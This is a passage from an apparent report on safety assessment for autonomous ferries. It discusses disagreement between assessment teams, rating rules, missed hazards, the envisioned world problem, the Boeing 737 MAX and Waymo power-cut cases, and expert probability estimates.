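Assessors of a new ferry will often have to assume things they can't check. They can measure a pipe if they doubt its length, but they can't look up how many ferries an operator will supervise if the control centre hasn't been designed yet. If the project puts an assumption in the concept of operations, two teams will produce more similar results, but both will be wrong if the centre turns out differently.

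A single team is also likely to underestimate how much another team would disagree. Lauridsen and colleagues mention an earlier European exercise on system reliability in which the error ranges the teams gave were significantly narrower than the spread between their best estimates. A reader with only one assessment would therefore have been too confident, even after allowing for its stated uncertainty.

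### Two hospital groups with the same method

The ASSURANCE teams used different methods, so their results do not show what would happen if every team used the same one. A study of FMEA in English hospitals comes closer to showing this. In 2009, Nada Atef Shebl, Bryony Dean Franklin and Nick Barber recruited two groups, each including several professions, from two teaching hospitals in the same National Health Service trust. The groups worked separately but followed the same steps to analyse how staff prescribe, give and monitor the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin.

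Both groups mapped the same main steps in the process, and a researcher who followed pharmacists on their ward visits for two weeks recorded the same steps. But according to AHRQ PSNet, an American patient safety website, the groups reached different conclusions about what could go wrong and how severe it would be.

The groups drew on two hospitals, so a few differences may reflect local practice. Even so, the study is a warning for workshops like the one in Trondheim, where everyone worked from the same diagram of a floating log. Even when everyone agrees on the sequence of events, another group might see different weak points in it.

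### What rating rules can do

If people differ because they interpret a rating scale differently, a natural remedy is to write stricter rules. Khastgir and colleagues tried this for automated road vehicles. They worked with ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, which requires three ratings for each hazardous event:

- Severity, from S1 to S3, is how badly people could be hurt.
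- Exposure, from E1 to E4, is how often the vehicle is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous.
- Controllability, from C1 to C3, is how hard it would be for the driver or others to avoid harm.

A table in the standard converts the three ratings into a safety integrity level, from A (least demanding) to D (most demanding). The table in effect adds the ratings, so a total of ten gives level D, nine gives C, eight gives B and seven gives A. Anything lower requires only ordinary quality management.

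Small disagreements can therefore change the final level. If two teams both choose S3 and E4, but one chooses C3 and the other C2, they arrive at levels D and C. If they also differ by one step on severity, they can end up at D and B. Higher levels require more testing and other work, and Khastgir and colleagues point out that the cost pushes the industry towards lower ratings. Controllability seems especially open to argument for a driverless vehicle, because the team first has to decide whether a remote operator counts and how quickly that person could react.

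Khastgir and colleagues held a workshop with international experts on functional safety and gave them rules for rating severity and controllability. They gave no rules for exposure because they expected that rating to stay constant for the system and scenario they used. They report that the rules reduced variation, and they revised them after the experiment. They warn that experts will rely on their own interpretations wherever the rules are incomplete or unclear.

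Training seems to have a similarly limited effect. Khastgir and colleagues cite a study of a system for classifying the human causes of accidents. Training made the analysts more consistent, but their classifications still varied significantly, both between analysts and when the same analyst repeated the task.

Rules make results easier to compare, but not necessarily more accurate. Khastgir and colleagues acknowledge this point, which Goerlandt and colleagues made about quantitative risk analysis. If a rule leaves out an important factor, every team that follows it will miss that factor too. The teams will then agree with each other, when a disagreement might have revealed the mistake.

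*A novel risk assessment process* (Bolbot, Theotokatos and colleagues, 2021) assessed an autonomous barge for inland waterways at an early design stage. Several experts rated the frequency and severity of each hazardous scenario. The analysts used the average as the score and preserved the experts' disagreement by using the standard deviation, which measures the spread of the ratings, to indicate uncertainty. The most critical hazards concerned situation awareness, remote control and propulsion.

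Each step on their frequency scale is a factor of ten. A rating of 3 means about once in a thousand ship-years, and a rating of 5 means about once in ten. A standard deviation of one step is therefore a considerable disagreement, which a table of averages would hide.

However, the standard deviation does not capture ignorance that the experts share. If they all know equally little about a hazard and make the same guess, it is zero. The experts also worked together in a series of sessions, so their ratings probably varied less than those of separate teams would have. The measure also excludes any hazard that nobody lists, because there are no ratings for it.

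### How much depends on the method

A different team may get a different result because it uses a different method, and a few researchers have tried to isolate this effect. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared fault trees, FMEA and STPA. They divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven to analyse software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and a system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft. Each group used every method once, each time on a different system, with two hours of training and two hours for the task.

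The groups had to write safety requirements for the software, such as what it must do if an input is missing. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner counted the requirements and sorted them into types.

| Average per method | Fault tree | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the requirements reported | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Share of the types of requirement found | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Minutes needed | 88 | 94 | 116 |

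Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the figures in the top row "recall", which normally means the share found of everything there is to find. But the three figures add up to one, so they appear to be shares of all the requirements the groups wrote down. A group using STPA contributed 44% of that combined list, but it may not have found 44% of what it should have, because the list's completeness is unknown.

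STPA still produced the longest lists and covered the most types, probably in part because the STPA groups took more time. They reported about 36% more requirements than the FMEA groups, but only about 10% more per minute. A longer list also doesn't necessarily contain the most important requirements.

The experiment provides little evidence about differences between teams, because no two groups used the same method on the same system. Students with little experience of safety analysis wrote all the reports, only three for each method. A professional who has used fault trees for twenty years might do better with them than with a method they had just learned.

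Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, and her co-authors applied it to an aircraft's wheel brakes and compared the results with those of the aviation industry's standard process. They found that STPA identified hazards the standard process had omitted, particularly in software, human factors and operations. The people who invented a method are likely to be unusually good at using it, so this comparison does not show what an average team would find. *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining* describes a project that tested four methods, including FMEA with a criticality ranking and STPA, on driverless haul trucks, autonomous underground coal mining and remotely controlled processing plants. Several teams would also have to apply the same method to the same mine to show how much a result depends on the people.

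### Why people do not notice what is missing

A team can check whether the entries on its own list make sense much more easily than it can judge how much the list leaves out. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested this in a set of experiments published in 1978 as *Fault Trees*.

One study used a fault tree for a familiar problem, a car that will not start. The tree divided the possible causes into branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems, vandalism and all other problems. Participants estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. Some saw the full tree, while others saw a version without three of the branches.

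People who saw a shorter tree should have counted the missing causes under "all other problems". Those who saw the full tree put about 8 failures out of 100 in that branch and another 39 under the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. People whose tree lacked those three branches should therefore have put about 47 under "all other problems", but they put 14. Another version left out the battery, the fuel system and other engine problems. People who saw that version should have put about 61 failures under "all other problems", but they put 23.

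These people knew the missing causes, such as a flat battery, and would have recognised them at once. But the tree looked complete enough that they did not search for more, and experienced car mechanics made the same mistake.

Part of the effect may have a less worrying explanation. Someone who cannot find a branch for the battery may reasonably count a flat battery as a fault in the starting system, in which case they have remembered the cause but put it under another branch. This could explain some of the missing failures, but probably not those caused by vandalism, which does not fit under the battery or the fuel system.

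The experiments also showed that people gave a cause more weight when it appeared as two branches of the tree instead of one. This matters for new systems because designers know some parts much better than others. If a ferry's fault tree has ten branches for sensors and one for "operator error", readers will probably overestimate the sensors' share of the risk and underestimate the operator's.

Assessing a crewless ferry is harder than the mechanics' task, because a mechanic who stops to think can remember the battery, but some of the ferry's hazards may be new to everyone. Many hazard lists also have no entry for "all other problems", so readers can easily assume that missing hazards pose no risk.

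### Comparing a hazard list with real incidents

The most direct way to find omissions is to compare a list of predicted failures with what goes wrong in practice. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, did this for the two hospital groups. They searched the trust's database for incidents involving the two antibiotics between January 2006 and January 2009 and found 22 that fitted the scope of the analysis.

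Thirteen of the 22 incidents (59%) were of types the groups had listed. Of the other nine, seven were omitted doses and two were prescriptions for the wrong route, such as into a vein instead of by mouth. Neither group had listed omitted doses, the failure staff reported most often.

Shebl and colleagues counted incidents, so the 59% is not the share of all possible failures that the groups had found. The nine incidents that the groups had missed belonged to only two types. The database also contained only incidents that someone had noticed and reported, and an omitted dose may be easier to see on a patient's chart than a miscalculated one.

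It is still striking that the groups missed such an ordinary failure. They mapped the process in detail and looked for ways each step could go wrong, and people who do this may forget that a step might not happen at all. The HAZOP guide word "none" covers this case, and STPA analysts check whether a missing control action would be unsafe. Another method might have helped, but the groups could also have found the problem by reading their own trust's records, since the incidents had all happened before the analysis or at about the time it began.

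Shebl and colleagues also asked outsiders to check the analysis. They wrote to the 56 health professionals who had not accepted an earlier invitation to join the groups, but only three replied, all senior doctors. One pointed out important failures that the two groups had missed, such as not checking for allergies or not recording the patient's weight and age. Another had nothing to add. Three replies are too few to measure anything.

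The database also had limits as a standard. The groups expected most failures at least monthly, while the staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them about once a year. The groups also gave higher severity scores. Shebl and colleagues suggest that group members may have imagined the worst effects, while people who report an incident already know what happened to the patient. If the patient was unharmed, the report can be a poor guide to what the same mistake might do next time.

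### Estimating what two teams have both missed

A new ferry has no incident database, but two teams can still learn something about what they missed by comparing their lists. Ecologists use the same idea to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They mark the fish in one catch, release them and look at the share of marked fish in a second catch.

The following numbers are an illustration and do not come from a real ferry. Suppose that team A finds 40 hazards and team B, working separately, finds 30. Twenty hazards are on both lists. Team A has then found 20 of the 30 hazards that team B found, which is two thirds. If team B's list is a fair sample of all hazards, team A has probably found about two thirds of the total as well:

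Estimated total = (40 × 30) / 20 = 60

Together the teams have found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different hazards, so the estimate suggests that about ten are still missing.

The calculation assumes that the teams find hazards independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. Neither assumption is realistic. Suppose that nobody on either team has worked in a control centre, and that 30 further hazards would occur only to someone who had. The teams' lists would not change, so the formula would still give a total of 60. The true total would be 90, and the teams would have missed 40 hazards instead of 10.

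Obvious hazards cause a similar error. If 18 of the 20 shared hazards, such as fire and collision, are so familiar that any team would list them, finding them is almost no evidence of how well the teams search for less familiar ones. Without those 18, team A has found 22 hazards and team B has found 12, with only two in common. The estimate for the less familiar hazards is then (22 × 12) / 2 = 132, and adding back the 18 obvious ones gives a total of 150. The estimated number of missing hazards from the same lists can be 10 or 100, depending on how the analyst treats the obvious ones.

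An analyst also has to decide which entries match, such as whether one team's "operator does not notice alarm" is the same hazard as the other's "messages appear in the wrong corner". A generous analyst who finds 25 matches gets an estimated total of 48 hazards, with three missing. A strict analyst who finds 15 gets an estimated total of 80, with 25 missing.

The formula can also overestimate the total number of hazards. If one team consists of software engineers and the other of mariners, they may look in different places and find few of the same hazards, and this small overlap will make the estimate too high. But teams assessing a new type of ship will more often overlap too much, because few people know the technology, and the formula will then underestimate the total.

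An assessor can therefore learn more from a small overlap than from a large one. If two similar teams produce very different lists, many hazards are probably missing from both. If the lists are nearly the same, the teams may have found almost everything, or they may have the same gaps in their knowledge.

### When disagreement is useful

Differences between teams are a problem for a regulator who needs one answer, but they can help a designer who wants to find weak points. In the illustration, the first team listed 40 hazards and the second found 10 more that the first had missed. Variation between workshops is therefore less of a weakness if someone holds more than one workshop and combines the lists.

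The teams should list hazards separately before comparing their lists, because people who hear the first suggestions are likely to suggest similar ones. They should not remove a hazard just because only one team found it, since the second team is there to find hazards the first missed.

Averaging the estimates of "once in 270 years" and "once in seven million years" would hide the fact that the teams had counted different causes. The ASSURANCE coordinators learned more by breaking the estimates into parts and checking where they diverged. They found that the teams had different ideas of what a catastrophic rupture was, which no single team could have learned from its own report.

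Khastgir and colleagues discuss a proposal to have a second team check the first team's assumptions and biases, and they conclude that the car industry doesn't have the time or the people for it. This may be true of a manufacturer that has to rate a long list of hazards before a production deadline, but a second analysis would be easier for a small ferry project. Hoem's session took only two hours, and although the preparation took longer, a second group could have used the same diagram and background document.

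A second group of similar people would still not find every omission. Combining the two hospital lists would not have revealed the omitted doses, because neither group had thought of them. Finding them took the reports that nurses, doctors and pharmacists wrote when something went wrong, a different kind of evidence that the operator of milliAmpere2 would have had no way to provide.

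## Imagining work that nobody does yet

Hospital staff could report omitted doses because they were already doing the work that the two groups had analysed. Nobody yet works on shore as the only person responsible for a crewless canal ferry, so a team assessing that job has to imagine how soon an operator would notice a message, what they would take it to mean, and what they would do if a second ferry sent one at the same time. These guesses become assumptions in the assessment, often without anyone writing them down.

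### The envisioned world problem

Human factors specialists call this the envisioned world problem. Woods and Dekker (2000) described it in *Anticipating the effects of technological change*, in connection with their studies of future air traffic control. They argue that new technology changes the roles of people and machines, creates new sources of error and often puts more pressure on operators. Specialists need to predict these effects before a mature system exists, while designers can still change it. But their evidence comes from people doing today's job, and the new system will change that job, including what counts as skill and how things go wrong.

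*Addressing the envisioned world problem* (Miller and Feigh, 2019) lists the four difficulties that Woods and Dekker identified. One is that people can imagine many versions of the future system. An engineer may picture one operator with one ferry, while a colleague pictures three operators sharing twelve. If both estimate how often an operator would react too late, their estimates are for different systems.

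Every description of a future system also leaves out much of what working in it would involve. The concept of operations for milliAmpere2 did not cover the shore control centre, and even one that did would probably not specify who watches the ferry while the operator is calling an ambulance.

The ideas may also be ungrounded, meaning disconnected from research or even contradicted by it. A plan might rely on someone who has watched a quiet screen for hours to take over within seconds, which people are known to do poorly. Finally, advocates tend to be overconfident. They expect that if engineers can build the system, it will have the predicted consequences and no others. The MUNIN project's favourable estimate, which left out the operators ashore, is an example.

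These difficulties probably make one another worse. A vague plan is hard to prove wrong, because its supporters can answer any objection by saying the final design will deal with it. Miller and Feigh add that there is no obvious way to overcome the four difficulties.

### Why imagined futures look like the past

Research reviewed in *Unravelling future thinking* (Colin, Martin and colleagues, 2021) shows that people imagine the future by recombining memories of particular events with general knowledge. Brain imaging shows activity in the same regions when people remember an event and when they imagine one. An engineer who pictures a shore control centre is therefore likely to assemble it from places they know, such as a ship's bridge, an office or an air traffic control room.

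People also imagine an event less concretely and in less detail the further away it is in time, which biases their judgements and predictions. A team could probably describe next month's ferry trial quite well but would have only a general idea of an ordinary day in the control centre five years later, even though an assessment covers many more ordinary days than trials.

Colin and colleagues also report that people can mistake an event they imagined in detail for one that really happened. A vivid scenario might therefore make workshop participants feel they have seen the ferry in operation when they have only seen a story about it. This is an inference, because researchers first defined future thinking as imagining events in one's own life, not in a technical workshop.

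Hardly anyone has tested whether the inference holds. Colin and colleagues searched nine human factors journals and conference series and found 56 relevant publications. Most dealt with short-term anticipation, such as expecting an error or a heavy workload, or with remembering to carry out an intention. Only five dealt with thinking about the future more generally, and none properly explained how people do it.

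### New technology and new work

Miller and Feigh distinguish a change in technology, meaning the tools people use, from a change in work, meaning who does it, how the organisation divides it up and what demands it makes. They draw these as the two axes of a chart, with the present system in one corner and the future system diagonally opposite.

Miller and Feigh argue that a change in technology never quite moves a system along one axis only. When hospitals replaced paper records with electronic ones, doctors still treated the same patients, but their job changed in ways nobody had intended. They spent more time entering data, and the screens did not match the order in which they worked.

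A better radar on a conventional bridge would change the technology but little of the work. A ship controlled from shore changes both a great deal, because its sensors and software are new and the tasks of the lookout, engineer and captain pass to a program, to an operator on land or to nobody. How much the work changes also depends on staffing. MF Estelle's technology has changed a great deal, but its work has changed less as long as a deck officer is on board. Without the officer, assessors would have to imagine much more, even though the ferry and its software were the same.

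Designers of such future systems commonly build the technology first, install it and let the operators adapt. The operators then invent workarounds or reject the system. Miller and Feigh cite an American air traffic control project that took 14 years, cost $5 billion and never entered service. They blame its failure on a narrow focus on technology.

They recommend starting with the work instead. The team imagines the future situation with today's equipment still in place and looks for what stops working. In their own field, human spaceflight, a radio message between Earth and Mars takes 4 to 20 minutes each way. Astronauts on Mars could not rely on mission control for immediate advice, so the team would have to decide who takes over that work before choosing software to support it.

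For a ferry, the same exercise would mean imagining the present bridge equipment moved to an office on land. The operator could no longer look over the side, smell smoke or send someone to see why a pump had stopped. Before anyone decided on a camera, a list of these losses would show what information and help the operator needs.

The approach depends on the assumption that most constraints on today's work will still apply. This is reasonable for currents, shallow water and the rules for avoiding collisions. It is less reliable for problems that a crew solves so routinely that nobody thinks of them as work, because a description of the present job may omit them. The evidence is also limited. Miller and Feigh support the approach with argument and a case study, but did not compare the two approaches on the same project.

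### Rehearsing a job before it exists

*To Intervene or not to Intervene* (Dekker and Woods, 1999) describes a way to study future work with real practitioners. Aviation planners wanted pilots to choose their own routes and keep their own distance from other aircraft. Air traffic controllers would stop directing each flight and step in only when something unusual happened, which is known as management by exception. The shore operator of an autonomous ferry would have a similar role.

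Dekker and Woods invited four working controllers with an average of almost 14 years' experience, along with a pilot and a flight dispatcher. They prepared the group for its future roles with invented pages from future handbooks, and represented the new workplace with airspace maps and still pictures of a radar screen. They then presented a "future incident", a failure or near miss that could happen if the plan went ahead.

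In the incident the article describes in detail, two streams of traffic crossed. One aircraft had just reported that it was starting to climb when its radio and altitude reporting failed. The controllers knew its last reported altitude, about 33,000 feet, but one of them pointed out that it could already be at 37,000.

One controller wanted to take direct control of all the incoming aircraft. The others objected that this would cause "a mad scramble". The group then considered asking every pilot to announce each manoeuvre, but one controller said he would be too busy to listen. Taking control of only the leading aircraft seemed risky, because the pilots behind them would still choose their own paths. A general warning would not help much if nobody knew where the silent aircraft was going. In the end, one controller asked whether they had to do anything, and another suggested that the incoming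 pilots would see the danger better than the controllers could.

The planners had described the job as waiting for enough evidence and then deciding how to intervene. In the rehearsal, the controllers had to decide when to intervene, how many aircraft to control and how much freedom to take from each pilot, and each decision affected the others. If they intervened early, they had to restrict many aircraft with little justification, because they did not know which ones were involved. Waiting gave them more information but less time to act on it.

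An automatic alarm would not remove this dilemma. Dekker and Woods argue that designers usually set such alarms to go off either too early to mean much or so late that the person takes over in the middle of a crisis. They recommend that the machine show when it is having more and more difficulty. For example, a ferry's software could show that the ferry was using steadily more thrust to hold its position against a current. The operator could then investigate before the ferry reached its limit.

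The study involved only six people, who worked without a time limit and could all talk to one another. Dekker and Woods also chose incidents that were likely to expose weaknesses. The results therefore cannot show how often a controller would face this dilemma or how often it would end in an accident, but they do show that the plan left out the hardest part of the job. Other incidents in the series, including thunderstorms and a loss of cabin pressure, confirmed that the three decisions depended on one another.

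Dekker and Woods go further and claim that training and experience cannot remove the dilemma. They are probably right that waiting will always provide more evidence but take up time. But their study could not show how well controllers would handle the dilemma after several years in the job.

### Work as imagined and work as done

Work as imagined is how designers, managers and procedure writers suppose people carry out a task, while work as done is how people actually do it. The two nearly always differ, often for good reasons. Instructions cannot cover every situation, equipment has faults, and people short of time find quicker ways to get an acceptable result.

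Aviation already had a procedure for aircraft that lose radio contact, but participants in the air traffic study could not agree on what one such crew would do. One controller expected it to go to the nearest suitable airport. Another thought it would fly to its approach point and circle until its planned arrival time. The pilot doubted that most crews would carry on to their home base. Dekker and Woods conclude that a procedure indicates only what a crew might do.

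An assessor of an existing ship can spend a few days on board looking for differences between work as planned and work as done. A new crewless ferry has no work as done to compare with its concept of operations. An expert can still notice that an instruction is impractical, but only by relying on experience of another job.

The difference also changes over time. *Development of Rasmussen's risk management framework for analysing multi-level sociotechnical influences* (2022) points out that people develop new habits as they become familiar with a technology, and that analysts cannot easily foresee them. Designers may then change the technology to suit these habits, which leads to more new habits. Suppose that a ferry's object detector often mistakes floating leaves for something solid. In the first week, the operator checks every alarm. After a year, the operator may assume from the time of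 year that an alarm was caused by leaves and dismiss it. An assessment made before launch is more likely to describe how the operator works in the first week.

This is a problem for methods that search for hazards in a concept of operations. The same article discusses one of them, systems-theoretic early concept analysis, which is related to STPA. The method seems to assume that analysts can specify the goals and control actions before the system enters service. The article questions how well this works when operators meet a situation that nobody foresaw, since their goals depend partly on the situation.

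### What a ship's officer can bring ashore

Experience on a ship's bridge is still valuable in a shore control centre. An officer knows the collision rules and how other mariners interpret them, and is more likely than a programmer to consider that a harbour may be full of hired boats with inexperienced drivers on a public holiday.

Other skills depend on being aboard. An officer on the bridge can feel an unusual vibration or notice from the movement of the deck that the ship is turning more slowly than it should. The operator ashore has only the information that someone decided to send. The officer has one ship to look after, has been following its voyage, and usually knows what led up to a problem. The operator may first look closely at a ferry after it has called for help.

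Experience can even mislead. A skilled officer may expect a remotely controlled vessel to respond as quickly as it would to controls on board, although the video and the command both take time to travel over the link. An expert who makes the same mistake in a workshop will underestimate the response time, possibly with more confidence than a beginner would.

The usefulness of seafaring experience also depends on who takes the job. The first shore operators will probably be former mariners, but their successors may have spent their whole careers on land. Assessors who count on an operator's "good seamanship" are assuming that operators will have worked at sea, which may stop being true after ten or fifteen years.

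For *The human element in future Maritime Operations* (2020), Steven Mallam, Salman Nazir and Amit Sharma interviewed ten subject-matter experts about how they expected this work to change. They analysed the answers using grounded theory, in which researchers develop categories from the material instead of choosing them beforehand. The four main themes were trust, awareness and understanding, control, and training and the organisation of work. A fifth covered practical questions about introducing autonomous ships.

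Ten interviews can show which subjects experts consider important, but not how common each view is in the industry. More importantly, the experts were describing what they expected of work that hardly existed. Their agreement that operators will need new training, for example, would be a good reason to plan for it, but would not establish what it should contain.

The themes also resemble long-standing concerns about automation in aircraft and control rooms. This may be because the same problems will occur at sea, which would make the older industries a useful guide, or because people imagine the future from what they already know. The interviews alone cannot show which explanation is right. An assessor has to look at a system in service to find out whether an assumption about its operators was correct.

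### The pilots in the Boeing 737 MAX assessment

The Boeing 737 MAX is a new version of an airliner that has been flying since the 1960s. Its pilots' job and cockpit were familiar, so its assessors had much less to imagine than the assessors of a crewless ferry, but they still made an assumption about the pilots that turned out to be wrong.

The aircraft had a new software function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). It moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. Boeing considered what would happen if MCAS activated when it should not, and classed the hazard as "major" in normal flight, which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic".

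The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) examined this reasoning in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*. In its classification, Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem, pull back on the controls, and use the electric trim to relieve the force they felt. If necessary, they would follow a memorised procedure for a stabiliser that moves by itself. Boeing also assumed that none of this would require exceptional skill or strength.

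Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by making the stabiliser move as MCAS would move it. The test did not reproduce the failures that could cause this movement, such as a faulty sensor. The pilots therefore felt the nose go down and saw the trim wheel turn, but did not receive the other warnings a faulty sensor would have produced.

In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and all 189 people on board died. In March 2019, the same kind of failure on an Ethiopian Airlines flight led to a crash that killed 157 people. In both cases, the control column was also shaking to warn of a stall, and alerts warned the pilots that their instruments gave conflicting readings. The pilots had to work out which of several problems was the urgent one while MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

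A different Lion Air crew had encountered the same fault in the same aircraft the day before the first accident. They eventually switched off the electric trim and landed safely. The Safety Board found that the crews on all three flights responded differently from one another, and that none responded as Boeing had assumed in its classification.

More experienced pilots or engineers probably wouldn't have solved the problem. Boeing had plenty of both, and its engineers could work out which warnings a bad sensor would trigger. The test measured how a pilot would respond to a moving stabiliser, whatever the cause. A better question would have been what the pilot would see, hear and feel if that sensor failed, and what they would do first. Answering it would have required simulating the whole failure, but no new knowledge about aircraft.

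A human factors specialist might have been more likely to ask this, so the choice of experts still matters. The Safety Board recommended that the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft, work with industry and human factors experts to develop better ways to test assumptions about pilots. It also wanted Boeing to consider the combined effect of all the alerts and indications that could accompany a failure.

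### The robotaxis in the San Francisco power cut

Waymo operates driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected about a third of the city and switched off many traffic lights. Several Waymo cars stopped in the road or at junctions and held up traffic, and the company suspended its service. The California Public Utilities Commission, which issues permits for driverless taxi services, said it was looking into the incident.

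Waymo (2025) gave its own explanation a few days later in *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. They can usually do this without help, but sometimes send a request for a person at a remote centre to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

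The company introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment, and says they worked in smaller power cuts. The implied assumption was that only a few cars would need help at any moment. This was probably true when the fleet was small and on most days after it grew, but it was false when one event caused many cars to request help for the same reason.

A simple calculation shows how sharply such a system can change. The numbers are invented, because Waymo's explanation does not give the number of operators or the waiting times. Suppose 500 cars share 20 remote operators. Each car drives for an hour before it needs help, and each request takes an operator one minute to handle. On average, about eight operators are busy, so 20 seems more than enough.

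Now suppose that a power cut makes each car ask for help after every six minutes of driving. The operators can answer 20 requests a minute at most. Once they are all constantly busy, the average length of a full cycle of driving, waiting and receiving help is:

500 cars / 20 answers per minute = 25 minutes

In each 25-minute cycle, a car drives for six minutes, waits 18 minutes for an operator and receives help for one minute. At any moment, about 120 cars are moving, 20 are receiving help and 360 are waiting. The software is no worse than it was the day before, and operators handle each request just as quickly.

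Doubling the staff to 40 would still leave about 220 cars waiting. Waymo's main remedy was to give the cars information about power cuts, so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively and depend less on confirmation. In the example, 20 operators would again be enough if each car could drive for half an hour between requests. But this reduces delays by relying more on the software, so an assessor would have to ask how often the cars would cross when they should have waited.

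Waymo already knew that power cuts happen and that its cars might request help at dark junctions. An expert on power networks or emergency management might have warned it about a large outage, but Waymo needed to ask which single event could make a large part of its fleet request help at once. A team could ask the same question about ferries. Fog, a failed mobile network or interference with satellite navigation could affect every ferry in a harbour, and a workshop cannot examine this if its scenario includes only one ferry.

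The two cases show that most of the relevant knowledge already existed, but nobody had combined it into a test with realistic warnings or realistic demand. They do not show that a team with a list of good questions would have prevented either outcome. A new system rests on hundreds of assumptions, and after an accident, investigators can nearly always find a question that would have exposed the wrong one. They also study failures much more often than assumptions that turned out to be right.

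### Simulators, prototypes and future users

Simulators let people face dangerous situations safely and can replace some guesses about reaction times with measurements. But they reproduce only the conditions somebody decided to include, as Boeing's test showed. Miller and Feigh distinguish between staged settings, where practitioners work through a realistic future situation, and simpler laboratory tasks, which researchers can control more precisely. Laboratory results are hard to apply to real work because the tasks leave out so much of its context. Researchers also lack good measures of how faithfully a simulation represents the future job.

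Simulator sessions are also short. Someone who comes to a simulator for an afternoon expects something to go wrong, so they are probably more alert than an operator on a fortieth quiet night shift. A project could run full shifts for several weeks, with nothing happening on most of them, to get a better idea of how boredom affects people. Few small ferry projects could afford this, and even several weeks would be too short to reveal habits that take a year to form.

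Prototypes make an underspecified idea more definite and, like a STEP diagram, can expose disagreements about it. They also let designers find out whether someone misreads a symbol or cannot reach a switch. Timing problems are harder to find this way because they may appear only when the software, communication link, operator and other ferries all have to work together, and by then changes are expensive.

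A trial with a real ferry is more convincing than a test of a screen, but if the safety operator on board takes over early, nobody learns whether the software would have handled the situation. Dekker and Woods make the same point about air traffic controllers, whose early interventions remove the evidence of whether they were needed. Passengers may also behave differently when a staff member is watching them.

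Future users can recognise impractical instructions and explain how people work around poor equipment. Dekker and Woods showed that practitioners can apply this knowledge even to a job that does not exist yet, if they first learn its rules and then have a specific problem to solve. Giving the air traffic controllers a silent aircraft to deal with probably revealed more than asking for their general opinion of free routes would have.

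However, the people in the design team are still substitutes for future users. They can predict what they would do in the first month more reliably than what they would do after three years. They also become less useful as they learn the system. A mariner who has helped to develop an interface for a year will no longer misunderstand it as a newcomer might, so the team needs new people for later tests.

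The behaviour of people outside the control centre also matters. *Development of Rasmussen's risk management framework* argues that designers should treat public, legal and regulatory concerns as part of the system, even though these lie outside the workplace. The Waymo backlog shows why this is useful for safety as well, since it began with the electricity supply and affected other drivers who had never agreed to take part in a driverless taxi service.

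The same article accepts that analysts cannot predict every situation an operator will face. It recommends cognitive work analysis, which starts from the limits that operators must respect in any situation and lets them choose how to stay within them. On a ferry, one such limit could be the time left before the current carries it against a bridge. A display of that time would help an operator whether the ferry was drifting because of a log, a failed motor or something no workshop had thought of. But the designers still have to know that the limit exists, and if they calculate the time from the ferry's normal thrust, the display will be wrong when weeds are wrapped around a propeller.

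## Asking experts for probabilities

Designers can correct an unrealistic assumption about the shore operator without knowing how often it would cause trouble, but a fault tree needs a probability at the end of every branch. For a crewless ferry, many of these probabilities have to come from experts. An analyst might ask a few mariners and engineers how often an operator will take more than a minute to answer a ferry's request for help. If they settle on 2%, the analyst enters 0.02 and treats it as a measured value.

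### What makes an estimate valid

In *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, Rae and Alexander (2017) reviewed research from psychology, economics and forecasting to find out when expert estimates of accident risk deserve trust. They compared estimating a risk to guessing the number of marbles in a jar. The guess is subjective, but the jar holds a definite number of marbles, so one guess can be better than another.

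Estimates can be judged on accuracy, certainty and calibration. If a jar holds 250 marbles, a guess of 240 is more accurate than a guess of 230. An estimate is more certain if it gives a narrower range, such as 240 to 260 instead of 200 to 300. Calibration is how well stated confidence matches results. If someone gives many ranges and is 90% sure of each, about 90% of them should contain the true value. If fewer do, the person is overconfident and the ranges are too narrow.

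Some researchers regard a risk assessment as a record of how people reached a decision, and think readers should judge it by whether the reasons are clear. Rae and Alexander accept this for assessments that only explain a decision. But when a project team uses an estimate to decide whether a ferry needs another safety measure, the team is treating the risk as real, so the estimate should describe that risk accurately.

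Estimates should also be consistent with one another, which researchers call coherence. For example, the probabilities of all possible outcomes must add up to one. Coherence is easier to check than calibration because it doesn't require data on what happened, but it is a weaker test. In *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, Wright, Bolger and Rowe compare a coherent but badly calibrated expert to a metre rule that is really 99 centimetres long, which gives consistent but wrong measurements.

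People often lose coherence when they add up risk over time. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, give the formula for an event that has the same chance f of happening in each of T periods, independently of the others:

P = 1 − (1 − f)^T

If a ferry has a 2% chance of a serious fire each year, its chance of at least one in 25 years is 1 − 0.98^25, or about 40%. Someone might mistakenly add the yearly chances and get 50%, or average them and get 2%. An assessor should therefore always tell the experts which period a question covers.

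Calibration is the harder test for accident risks because accidents are rare. A weather forecaster who says "70% chance of rain" on a hundred days can count how many were wet, but an expert who expects one fatal accident in 10,000 years cannot observe enough years to check the estimate. Rae and Alexander cite the argument that even the least demanding failure rates in standards for safety-critical systems are too low for anyone to demonstrate. They conclude that an expert who supplies such a figure is in practice endorsing the design and the process used to develop it.

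### Experts compared with everyone else

An expert could estimate a risk better than other people because they have information that others lack, such as a company's unpublished fault reports. They might also understand the mechanism, as a structural engineer knows how a loaded beam fails. Or they might be good at forecasting, whatever the subject.

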